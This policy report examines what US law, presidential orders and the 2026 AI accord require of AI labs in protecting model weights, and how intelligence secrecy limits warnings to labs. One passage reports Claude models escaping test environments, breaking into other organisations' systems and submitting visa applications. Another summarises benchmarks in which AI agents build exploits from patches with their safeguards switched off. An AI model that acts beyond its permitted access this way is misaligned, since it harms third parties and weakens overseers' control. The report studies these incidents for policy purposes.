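# Protecting intelligence sources and software exploits versus warning AI labs: what a government security baseline can reveal and require

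## What AI labs have to protect, and the two kinds of secret that could help them

A security baseline is a minimum set of protections that a government asks or requires an organisation to have. Banks, power companies and defence contractors have worked under such rules for decades. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence models, are newer candidates. A baseline for them could be a statute, a contract term, a presidential order or a voluntary agreement. Most of the measures in a baseline are ordinary, such as controlling who can log in, installing updates promptly and watching for very large files leaving the network. But the officials who write it may know things they are unwilling to publish. Intelligence agencies learn what foreign spies are trying to do, and some also keep a stock of unreported software flaws for their own hacking. A lab could use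 either kind of knowledge to defend itself, but the government has reasons to withhold both.

### What a lab holds

An AI lab's most important asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND, a US research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why a thief would want them more than anything else the lab has. Weights are the product of the computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements that make AI development expensive. A rival would have to pay for all of these again to reproduce the weights, while a thief who has them needs only computers to run the model and its architecture, the structure its designers fix before training starts. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The stolen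 copy would also run without the monitoring and restrictions that the company applies to its customers.

The loss is also permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert review, stresses that companies cannot recall a model's weights once they have released them publicly. The same is true of a stolen copy on a foreign state's own machines. RAND reported in 2024 that a leading model had already leaked permanently at least once, and perhaps twice.

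Model architectures and training methods are also worth stealing, and they are harder to guard than model weights. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a lab can watch for such a large transfer, and most people who use the model never need to read the whole file. An engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it, and many researchers need to know it to do their jobs. Much the same is presumably true of the ideas that make training cheaper or better.

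Labs also have to protect models they haven't released. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, a policy memo on AI and national security, note that labs typically use their most advanced models internally before, or instead of, releasing them, and that these models are often more capable than anything on sale. They wrote the memo after Anthropic, a US lab, disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had hacking abilities that the company judged too dangerous for public release. While that judgement stood, a spy who copied the model's weights would have had a hacking tool that the public could not get.

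### How a state could take it

RAND drew on published cases and interviews with 32 experts to compile 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, and found that attackers had already used the great majority of them somewhere. Most of the 38 involve network intrusion, insiders, suppliers or physical access.

An attacker working over the network can break in through faulty software, trick an employee out of a password, or find a less well guarded copy of the data. Insiders can take what they already have access to, whether for money, under threat, or because a foreign intelligence service placed them in the job. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and North Korean operatives who got IT jobs at US companies with stolen identities and AI-generated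 pictures. Attackers can also get around a lab's own defences through its suppliers, because the lab runs other companies' equipment, uses other people's code in its own, and lets vendors see some of its information. Physical attacks range from an armed break-in to the use of a $180 USB cable that, according to RAND, is enough to give an attacker full remote control of a device.

A state can also get much of a model's value without stealing its weights. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and anybody with an account can collect those outputs. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that distillation bypasses the insider-threat programmes and network security that labs have spent heavily on to protect their weights (CNAS, 2026).

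Outsiders cannot tell how often states try the more ambitious routes. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed reported that the vast majority of top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public, but nobody without access can check this. The experts agreed fairly well about what less capable attackers could do, but much less about what the most capable states could do. One of the most disputed items was whether those states have a ready supply of software flaws that nobody else knows about. So a lab deciding how much to spend on defending against a foreign intelligence service has to guess at the part of the threat that its government may know best.

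### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. One definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also covers poor procedures and weak internal controls, but the disputes over government secrecy concern flaws in software and hardware. An exploit is a working technique or program that uses a vulnerability. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be hard, because making a program crash is much easier than making it carry out an attacker's commands.

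A patch is an update that fixes a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so even a careful customer has no patch to install. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix it. Once a patch exists, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but attackers can still use it against anyone who is slow to update, which is the first attack route on RAND's list.

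### Classification and clearance

Classification is a government's system for marking information whose release would harm national security and limiting who may see it. The United States has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, which rank information by the damage officials expect from its disclosure. A security clearance is the government's decision that a particular person may see material up to a given level. According to Gekker and colleagues, the investigation for a clearance covers the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and travel, substance use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media, and sometimes includes a polygraph test. Companies need a separate approval, called a facility clearance, before they can take on classified work. Even with a clearance, an employee may see only the classified information their job requires.

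Classified information cannot go into a published baseline, and an engineer who would have to act on it cannot see it without a clearance. Gekker and colleagues, who drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, describe labs as private companies that face state attackers but have only limited access to classified intelligence about those attackers. The experts ranked better sharing of threat information and incident reports as the second most important of the AI security priorities they considered.

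### Source secrets and vulnerability secrets

A source secret is information about an adversary that, if released, could expose how the government got it. Agencies want to protect their "sources and methods", meaning the people, access and techniques they use to collect intelligence. Suppose an agency is reading a foreign intelligence service's messages and learns that the service's officers plan to recruit an engineer at an AI lab through a sham consulting firm. A warning would help the lab, but the foreign service might hear of it, ask who could have known, and change how it communicates. The agency would then learn nothing more from that channel, about AI labs or anything else.

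A vulnerability secret is knowledge of a flaw in a product. An agency that has found a zero-day in a make of firewall can use it to break into foreign networks that run the same firewall. If the agency tells the maker, the maker writes a patch, the administrators of those networks install it, and the exploit stops working there. The agency may have no informant or intercept to protect, but it loses the use of the flaw.

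A government can reword a warning to reveal less, but nobody can do the same with a patch. In the recruiting example, the agency can leave out the firm, the date and the engineer, and advise every lab to check consultants who offer its staff paid work. The labs get much of the benefit, and the foreign service learns little about how anyone found out, although general advice gives a lab less to search for and less reason to hurry. A patch changes the product and goes to every customer, so anyone can compare the product before and after to see what changed.

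A public warning from September 2026 shows how much an agency can reveal without discussing its sources. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA, which intercepts foreign communications), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies by name. They described the grey-market resellers the companies used to hide where their requests came from. They also recommended looking for abnormal accounts and patterns of use, subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, and comparing evidence across companies. The executive summary contains nothing on how the agencies found out. Three months earlier, CNAS had noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had documented distillation by named Chinese entities,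 so some of the evidence may have come from the labs' own records. Readers of the summary cannot separate that evidence from anything the agencies learned by spying, which helps protect the agencies' sources.

A patch, by contrast, can reveal the flaw it fixes. Skilled analysts have long found flaws by comparing patched and unpatched programs, often over days or weeks, and AI agents can now do this too. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 pairs of programs, one version with a real flaw and one with the fix, without the source code or a description of the flaw. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6, found and triggered the flaw in 88 cases and built a working exploit in 20. On a subset of 20 tasks, it succeeded five times when it had the fixed version to compare and twice when it did not, though that is a small sample. The main experiments measured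 what the agents could do with the models' safeguards switched off, so someone with an ordinary account might not get the same results.

In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) used only publicly available models. They started from public fixes to the Linux kernel, the core of Android. Their agents produced working exploits for 17 of 152 candidate flaws, at a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and $321 each. The fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones, counting only the eight combinations of flaw and phone that received a fix during the study.

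An exploit can therefore remain useful for some time after disclosure. Attackers can study the patch to find the flaw and use it against anyone who hasn't installed the update, so a flaw that one agency held alone may for a while be in many more hands. A lab that updates within hours is safer than before, but a supplier of the lab that takes six months may be worse off until it updates. Disclosure is still bad for the agency, since the targets it cares about most are probably among the quicker ones to update.

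Some secrets are of both kinds. If the agency reads the foreign service's messages by exploiting a flaw in its phones, a careless warning could reveal both the flaw and the access, and a patch for the phones would end the access that the warnings depend on. Or the agency may have learned of a zero-day by watching foreign hackers use it. A patch would then protect the labs, but the hackers might infer from its timing that someone had been watching them.

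The central question is what a government can tell labs, or require of them, in a baseline whose reasoning rests partly on a source secret or a vulnerability secret. The government can require labs to vet their consultants, or to take a certain class of device off the internet, without revealing what prompted the rule. But the lab then pays for a measure without knowing the threat behind it, and cannot judge whether a cheaper one would have worked as well.

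## What US law and presidential orders say about security rules for AI labs

So far the federal government has given AI labs far more advice than binding rules. Four documents issued between December 2025 and September 2026 affect how labs guard their models: a section of the annual defence act, Executive Order 14409, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), and an accord that six companies signed with President Trump. The first three place almost all their duties on federal agencies. Nothing in them, or in press accounts of the accord, requires a lab to protect its model weights in any particular way, although NSPM-11 gives agencies some leverage over labs that sell to them.

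| Provision | Who has to do what | What may stay secret | Can a lab refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 6601 of the defence act | NSA's director must write guidance against theft by foreign states | Possibly all of it | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409, section 3 | The Treasury, NSA and CISA must build a hacking benchmark and a voluntary framework | The benchmark | Yes |
| NSPM-11, section 4(c) | Defence, energy and intelligence officials must develop partnerships with labs | Not specified | Yes |
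| NSPM-11, section 5(e) | Defence and intelligence officials must set baseline practices for national security agencies | Not specified | It does not apply to labs directly |
| NSPM-11, section 3(d) | An unnamed official must issue an annex | All of it | Unknown |
| NSPM-11, section 3(b) | Agency heads must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies | Not specified | Yes, at the price of the contract |
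| White House Accord | Six companies promise controls, audits and board oversight | Not specified in press accounts | Yes |

### NSA's guidance against theft

Section 6601 of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly statute that sets US defence policy, became law on 18 December 2025. The text archived in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the director of NSA to develop guidance for defending AI technologies "from technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The director must identify weaknesses in advanced AI, focusing on problems specific to protecting it from theft or sabotage. The guidance must also identify the parts of the supply chain and the development process that would help an adversary who gained access to them, and set out strategies for detecting attacks and recovering from them.

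Such guidance could fill a gap, since NSA is one of the few organisations that might know what the best-equipped states can do. But Congress let the director decide how much of that knowledge to include and who sees it. The director "shall publish" the guidance to share with agencies, researchers and companies "as determined appropriate by the Director, at unclassified or classified levels".

The two halves of that instruction are in tension, because publishing normally means making something public. Yet a director who circulated a classified document to a few companies with cleared staff could fairly claim to have complied. Congress also set no deadline in section 6601, so someone who searched for the guidance and found nothing could not tell whether NSA had yet to write it or had sent it to a few readers at the Secret level.

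The section imposes no duties on labs. They do not have to follow the guidance or help write it, since the director may work with companies only "on a voluntary basis".

Two earlier bills would have required unclassified security guidance that AI labs could read. A House bill of June 2025, archived in AGORA as the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), called for an "AI Security Playbook" in two parts. The first would contain detailed methods and intelligence assessments, which NSA could put in a classified annex. The second would contain general guidelines and best practices, in an unclassified form suitable for sharing with people in the private sector. The U.S. Senate's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Todd Young, would have made the detailed best practices unclassified too, with an optional classified annex and a separate set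 of classified materials for briefing "service providers".

An engineer without a clearance could count only on general advice under the House bill, but would get detailed practices under Young's bill, although NSA could reserve the evidence behind them for classified briefings. Both bills also required a public version of the final report to Congress, due 270 days after enactment in the House bill and 365 days after in Young's.

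Section 6601 follows much of Young's wording but omits the guaranteed unclassified part, the deadlines and the public report. It also omits Young's list of measures for the guidance to cover, which included staff vetting, control of network access, counterintelligence and procedures to protect model weights. Without such a list, a thin document would meet the section's terms about as well as a thorough one.

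Section 6601 may also be narrower in scope. Both bills defined theft to cover architectures and "core algorithmic insights" as well as weights, and to include theft through "exploitation of public interfaces", which would presumably include distillation. They also covered well-resourced attackers other than states. Section 6601 adds no definition of theft and mentions only nation-state adversaries. NSA would have to decide whether guidance about "nation-state adversaries" should cover the six Chinese companies that NSA, CISA and the FBI accused of distillation in September 2026.

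Neither bill would have bound the labs. The House bill asked NSA to identify any levels of security that would need substantial government involvement in building or overseeing AI, and to analyse a hypothetical project to build advanced systems inside a highly secure government facility. But it specified that nothing in the request for security levels authorised "any regulatory or enforcement action". Between the bills and the statute, labs therefore lost assured access to information, but no enforceable rule.

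### A secret test and a voluntary framework

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic disclosed the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with a policy of protecting American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries". But its instructions are mostly about hardening government computers, finding and fixing software flaws through a new clearinghouse, and learning early what new models can do.

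Section 3 gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how good a model is at hacking. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab might learn that its model is covered without learning what the tests were.

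The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark. One plausible reason is that a realistic hacking test would include techniques that the NSA uses or has seen foreign services use. Another is that a developer who knew the test could train a model to score just below the threshold. Both are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but weaker reasons to withhold a model's result from the lab that built it.

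The order attaches few consequences to designating a model as covered. It required the agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model is covered. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

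None of this requires the lab to guard the model more closely. Even if NSA concluded that an unreleased model was a powerful hacking tool, the lab could go on storing it as before. The section's cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements are conditions on the access that developers give the government. The natural reading is that they protect the lab's model from leaking out of a federal agency.

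In section 3(c) of the order, Trump specified that section 3 does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This disclaimer covers only section 3 and concerns permission to build or release a model, so a rule on how to store weights, issued under another law, would not obviously conflict with it. Officials would have to find such a law, because the order itself gives them no authority to write the rule.

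The framework is also secret, although the order didn't require that. The White House went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only a select group of companies would know the details. In a letter dated 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A company outside the select group can't tell what the others have agreed to, so the framework is a poor model for a baseline that smaller labs are supposed to copy.

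The order also gives NSA's director more power. The director already chose how widely to share the section 6601 guidance, and now designates covered models as well. Horizon, which places technical specialists in government jobs, points out in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that the director also commands US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations. One argument for this arrangement is that NSA has some of the government's best technical staff and doesn't have to ask another agency for access to its own secrets. But it also means that the official who decides what labs may hear runs the agency that could lose a source or an exploit by telling them. Horizon noted that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations. Their proposal was about testing models and would not by itself change who controls threat warnings.

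### Partnerships and baseline practices in NSPM-11

Three days after the executive order, Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on the use of AI in defence and intelligence. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and comes closest of the four documents to a programme for defending labs against spies.

Section 4(c) directs the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and NSA's director to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships are meant to help secure the country's most advanced AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". They may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in which experts play the attacker, help with vetting staff, shared security research, and better physical and digital protection for data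 centres. They may also include technical support similar to what defence contractors receive.

The list is close to what a worried lab would ask for, but every item on it is optional. Officials must develop partnerships, but they could do so through joint exercises and research without sharing any intelligence. Labs can decline. A lab that accepts gets no right to any particular warning, and the memorandum expressly creates no rights enforceable in court.

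Section 4(e) tells the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information about foreign AI that threatens US security or competitiveness. The Secretary of State must then draw up a strategy for sharing the findings with allies and partners, "as appropriate". The section does not name labs as recipients. If intelligence agencies discover a plan to steal weights, an American lab's best formal route to learning of it is still the optional list in section 4(c).

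Section 5(e) calls for a joint strategy on AI risk, with guidance that sets "baseline AI security practices" for "the national security enterprise". The memorandum defines that enterprise as the Department of War, the intelligence agencies, and other agencies that use national security systems or have a national security role. An AI lab is none of these, even if its model runs on their computers. The practices are for government bodies, although the stated aim of protecting "America's most critical AI systems" sounds broad enough to include a lab's unreleased model.

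Labs may still get some use from the section 5(e) practices, which a lab could read and adopt voluntarily, or later find in a contract. Officials must submit the strategy and guidance to four White House offices for review "prior to publication", so the drafters evidently expected to publish them. The drafters were more guarded in section 5(f), which covers methods for testing AI used in national security, including high-security systems. Those methods are to be written "at appropriate classification levels" and published only "where appropriate".

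Section 3(d) is a single sentence that provides for a classified annex "to address sensitive national security issues" but does not identify who will write it. The annex might describe threats to labs, or it might concern weapons unrelated to labs. Any instructions it contained about labs would reach a company only when an official turned them into a request, a briefing or a contract term that the company was allowed to see.

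The annex was due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The partnerships and the baseline practices were due within 120 days, by 3 October. It is unclear whether the agencies met these deadlines, and they could have done so without producing much public evidence. The annex is secret by design, partnerships can begin without an announcement, and the baseline practices have no publication deadline.

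### The accord concerns how models behave

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI, is the only one of the four documents in which companies make promises. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it with Trump on 29 September 2026, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk, whose AI business is part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that companies should have: internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor to check again, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

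The first layer treats cybersecurity as a danger from the model. The controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Companies should also ensure that their models do not break into other systems. Mascellino linked that wording to recent accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

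The government's follow-up has had the same focus. In October its new AI task force told labs to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). An Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, and this prompted the task force's first action, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

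The six companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quoted the White House's description of the controls, which are to monitor the alignment of models and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". As reported, the January standards address what a model might do to other people's systems but do not cover what a spy might do to the lab's own.

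The two problems overlap a little. A test environment that a model cannot leave is also harder for an intruder to copy files out of, and an auditor checking whether a model can escape might notice weaknesses that would help an intruder. But a lab could meet the reported terms in full and still have poor vetting, loose control over who can read the weights, and no plan for a bribed employee.

Earlier pledges of this kind did address theft. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights. Those commitments were also voluntary, and they were vague about how much protection was enough.

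Trump called the 2026 accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, observed that the December pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed on the dates. He therefore already meets the leading labs, and he has access to what US agencies know about foreign spying, so he could propose standards against theft. Press accounts of the meetings contain no sign that he has done so.

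### What the government can compel

The government has its clearest leverage over labs as a customer. Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 tells defence, intelligence and other agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. This covers subcontractors too. The provision grew out of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over control of how the company's model could be used. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* reports that Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms barring the model's use in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. The memorandum's main requirement is that no company be able to disable or materially change an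 AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

Security against theft is a secondary matter in the same policy, but it does call for "rigorous security and functionality measures" to protect the confidentiality of AI systems across the national security agencies. An agency could argue that a supplier with repeated, serious security failures had acted against that policy. The argument would be weak, because the memorandum makes the agencies responsible for securing those systems, and a company told only to be rigorous has little idea what would count as a breach.

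Termination would also be an awkward punishment for poor security, because a lab that loses its contracts may lose its working relationship with the agencies that could warn it, at a time when it is evidently vulnerable. The drafters seem to have seen this problem, at least in general, since agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year on grounds that include "threat intelligence sharing". An agency could therefore end other work with a lab over the military use of its models and keep the part of the relationship that helps both sides catch spies. But waivers are optional, and an agency head who grants one must personally report it to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days.

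Contract terms written in advance would work better than the threat of termination. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements. If they do, the baseline practices that section 5(e) sets for agencies could also bind their suppliers, including AI labs, without a new statute. An agency could write a demanding term without revealing the intelligence behind it.

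A security term in a government contract would bind only labs that want the contract, and perhaps only part of what they do. Agencies buy a working system, so a term about that system might protect the copy of the model's weights on a government network but not the copy on the lab's research computers, which hundreds of staff and contractors may be able to reach. A thief could steal the weights from either place, so to protect them an agency would have to write terms about how the lab runs its own business. A lab with large commercial sales might turn down the contract instead.

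The government also has coercive powers that none of the four documents mentions. Horizon reported that within weeks of NSPM-11, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one advanced model. The disclaimer in the executive order did not prevent this. However, the restriction only governed who could use the model and did not tell the lab how to store the weights or whom to hire.

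Congress could impose security duties on AI labs directly. The accord's signatories accepted that turning their promises into law may eventually make sense, but those promises, as reported, do not cover theft. Nguyen, who was NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to put the main elements of NSPM-11 into the next defence and intelligence bills. His list includes the rules on autonomous weapons, a ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, assurance and accountability mechanisms, and money for staff, computing and independent evaluation. It does not include a duty on labs to secure their own weights.

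## How the protection of intelligence sources limits what a company can be told

None of the four documents requires an agency that learns of a planned theft to tell the lab. Whether officials may tell it, and how much, depends on older rules written for all intelligence. Suppose the agency in the earlier example is the NSA, and it learns from a foreign service's messages that the service's officers plan to recruit an engineer through a sham consulting firm. The NSA's report must satisfy several rules before officials can tell anyone at the lab about it.

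### From the intercept to the lab

The National Security Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, requires the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, to protect sources and methods "from unauthorized disclosure". Congress strengthened this duty in 2022. The director must now also enforce policies for protecting sources and set "requirements" for handling intelligence instead of "guidelines", according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence*.

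The director's duty to protect sources covers only "unauthorized" disclosure, so a warning approved by the right official does not breach it. The Act also lets the director provide intelligence to any "other persons" the director considers appropriate, which could include a lab's head of security. Congress wants agencies to remove source details so that reports can circulate as widely as possible. But the director's duty to ensure "maximum availability" of intelligence applies only within the intelligence community, so the director can choose whether to share it with a lab.

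An intercepted message easily meets the test for classification that President Obama set in Executive Order 13526 of December 2009, reproduced on the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page. The government must own or control the information, which must fall into one of eight categories, including intelligence sources and methods. An authorised official must also be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that could reasonably follow from unauthorised disclosure.

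Under this test, officials must consider the harm from disclosing information, but not the harm to the lab from withholding it. The order does leave them some discretion. They "may" classify information but don't have to, and they must not when there is "significant doubt" about the need. They can also declassify it in exceptional cases where the public interest outweighs the need for protection, but these provisions are of little use to a lab that doesn't know the report exists.

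Suppose the NSA sends the report to the FBI, which has more contact with companies. By default, the FBI may share it without asking the NSA, both with other agencies and with any "U.S. entity" that meets the conditions for access. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) counts cleared private organisations as U.S. entities, so a lab with cleared staff could qualify. The NSA can prevent this by marking the report ORCON, short for "originator controlled". *ICPG 710.1*, a policy from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), says the marking lets the originating agency keep "knowledge, supervision, and control" of where a report goes. The FBI then needs consent from the NSA, which has the most to lose if the report is shared.

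The ORCON marking can greatly limit how widely a report is shared. An internal NSA article from 2006, published by The Intercept as *Taking More Counterterrorism Reporting Out of ORCON Channels* (2018), credited a recent effort to avoid ORCON with a 75 percent increase in the dissemination of counterterrorism reporting. NSA staff were describing their own success, and their goal was to share more within the intelligence community, not with companies. Still, if they could drop the marking from so many reports, some of those reports probably hadn't needed it.

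Anyone at the lab who sees the report must have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know". The order ties need-to-know to helping with a "governmental function", and guarding a lab's own commercial property is not obviously one. An agency could argue that the lab is assisting the government's work against foreign spies, but an official has to be willing to make that argument. The rule can also keep the information from people who could act on it. A cleared security chief could learn the name of the consulting firm and be unable to tell the engineer's manager or the staff who approve outside work.

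Obama's order has an emergency exception that lets an agency head disclose classified information to people without clearances if someone's life is in imminent danger, or if the disclosure is needed "in defense of the homeland". The exception overrides an ORCON marking, but the agency must reveal as little as possible to as few people as possible and promptly tell the originator. Stealing weights does not usually threaten anyone's life. "Defense of the homeland" more naturally suggests an attack, though an official might stretch the phrase to cover stopping a hostile state from taking a model with dangerous hacking abilities.

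Intelligence from a foreign partner comes with further limits. Under the order, officials presume that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information causes damage, so they need not describe the damage. Agency heads can adopt alternative safeguards for American secrets when operations require it, but *§ 2001.40* of the Code of Federal Regulations doesn't allow this for foreign government information. The United States also signs security agreements with other governments that restrict transfers to third parties, according to a federal regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile. Some of those governments don't want it known that they have signed. So if the report about the engineer came from an ally, American officials would normally have to ask the ally before telling the lab.

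### How a warning exposes its source

A warning can expose a source when few people knew the information in it. If only three officers in a foreign intelligence service knew the name of the consulting firm, and the lab's lawyers write to the firm, the service has only those three people and their phones to check. A more specific detail, such as the date of a planned dinner or a phrase copied from a message, might point to a single conversation.

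The timing of a lab's response can expose a source as much as the content of a warning can. If the lab suspends the consultant the morning after the officers discussed him, the officers may conclude that someone was listening. Waiting a month would make the connection less obvious, but by then the engineer may have taken the money.

The agency has the least control over how the lab reacts. A foreign service can infer that the lab has been warned if it sees the lab move an engineer to another project, cancel a supplier's access or reset every password on a Sunday night. Some attackers look for signs that they have been found out. According to an American source cited in *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*, an article in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, NSA hackers learned in late 2015 from the phones of senior Russian intelligence officers that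 the Russians would search the internet for news of an attack just before launching it.

US agencies have made similar arguments in court. After the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi was murdered in 2018, press-freedom groups sued for records of any duty to warn him. The agencies refused to confirm or deny that they had such records. In *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. CIA* (2021), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted their argument that confirming a record existed would show that the United States could collect information about a particular person at a particular time. A plotter who had mentioned Khashoggi over only one channel would then learn that the agencies were monitoring it. The judges added that targets might take countermeasures on suspicion alone.

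They also accepted the argument that agencies can't admit to having records whenever they have them and refuse to answer whenever they don't, because people would soon learn that a refusal meant the agency had none. Similarly, if a foreign service knew that American agencies always warned a lab about a plot they had discovered, it could infer that they had probably missed any plot that met no resistance.

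The ruling is only modest evidence of how often warnings do harm. The judges asked whether the agencies' predictions were "logical or plausible", a standard that gives officials the benefit of the doubt. The case was also about a public confirmation, which every foreign service could have read. Foreign services are less likely to learn of a private warning to two people at a lab, provided those people are careful about what they do next.

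### Weighing the gain against the loss

Before acting on intelligence, officials weigh what the action would achieve against the future intelligence they might lose. The US military calls this an intelligence gain/loss assessment. Planners who want to bomb a radio station or disable a computer network, for example, first ask what they have been learning from it. The National Security Act requires the director of national intelligence to set policies "to resolve conflicts" between sharing intelligence and protecting its sources, but Congress has not prescribed a formula.

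The gain from warning a lab depends on how likely the theft is to succeed, how much damage it would do and whether the lab could stop it if it knew. The loss depends on how likely the foreign service is to notice, what the source would have provided later and whether the agency has another way of getting it. The loss also depends on the kind of source, because losing an intercept means losing information, while a human informant might go to prison or be killed.

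Suppose warning a lab would cut the chance of a theft by 30 percentage points and raise the chance of losing the source by 20. On expected value alone, officials should warn the lab if the harm from the theft would exceed two-thirds of the source's remaining value. In practice, they would have to guess all of these figures. The source's value is perhaps the hardest to estimate, because much of it depends on the source revealing plots that nobody has thought of yet.

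Officials can also reduce the risk that a warning exposes the source. They might look for the same facts in public records and base the warning on those, or warn ten labs so that the real target does not stand out. They might refuse the foreign officer a visa and tell the lab nothing. When they do share information with the lab, they usually use a tearline (a passage rewritten for release at a lower classification) or brief cleared staff.

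### The duty to warn

US intelligence agencies have a standing duty to warn victims about one kind of threat, an "impending threat of intentional killing, serious bodily injury, or kidnapping". James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, formally established the duty in July 2015 in Intelligence Community Directive 191. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) quotes its terms. An agency that has "credible and specific information" about such a threat must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The duty covers foreigners as well as Americans, and it includes threats against a place of business.

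Stealing model weights does not meet this threshold, however much they cost to produce. emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?*, a blog post on the directive, quotes the directive's definition of serious bodily injury as an injury that creates "a substantial risk of death" or causes serious, permanent disfigurement or impairment. A thief can copy the weights without injuring anyone in this way. If a foreign service planned to storm a data centre or kidnap a researcher's child to get the weights, the duty would apply because of the danger to people, and the agency could meet it without mentioning the weights.

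The same post argues for a wider reading. It reports that the NSA had secretly treated threats to property as threats of "serious bodily harm" under other rules, and reasons that the agency should therefore have to warn a company like Sony of a major hack. That reading is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition. The reference to places of business gives it little support, since it widens the range of possible targets but not the list of harms.

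Even when someone's life is at stake, an agency may withhold the warning if it "would unduly endanger" personnel, sources, methods or operations. It may also deliver the warning anonymously, which protects the source but gives the victim less reason to believe it. If Congress copied the directive and added theft of model weights to the threats it covers, agencies could still withhold warnings when the source was most sensitive.

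Later rules have kept the focus on physical harm. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3374*, when an agency warns someone in the United States of an imminent threat under Directive 191, a statute requires it to tell the FBI director immediately. Congress said its concern was lethal plotting, mainly by Iran. The FBI's notification rule, listed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"*, also covers threats to life and threats of serious bodily injury.

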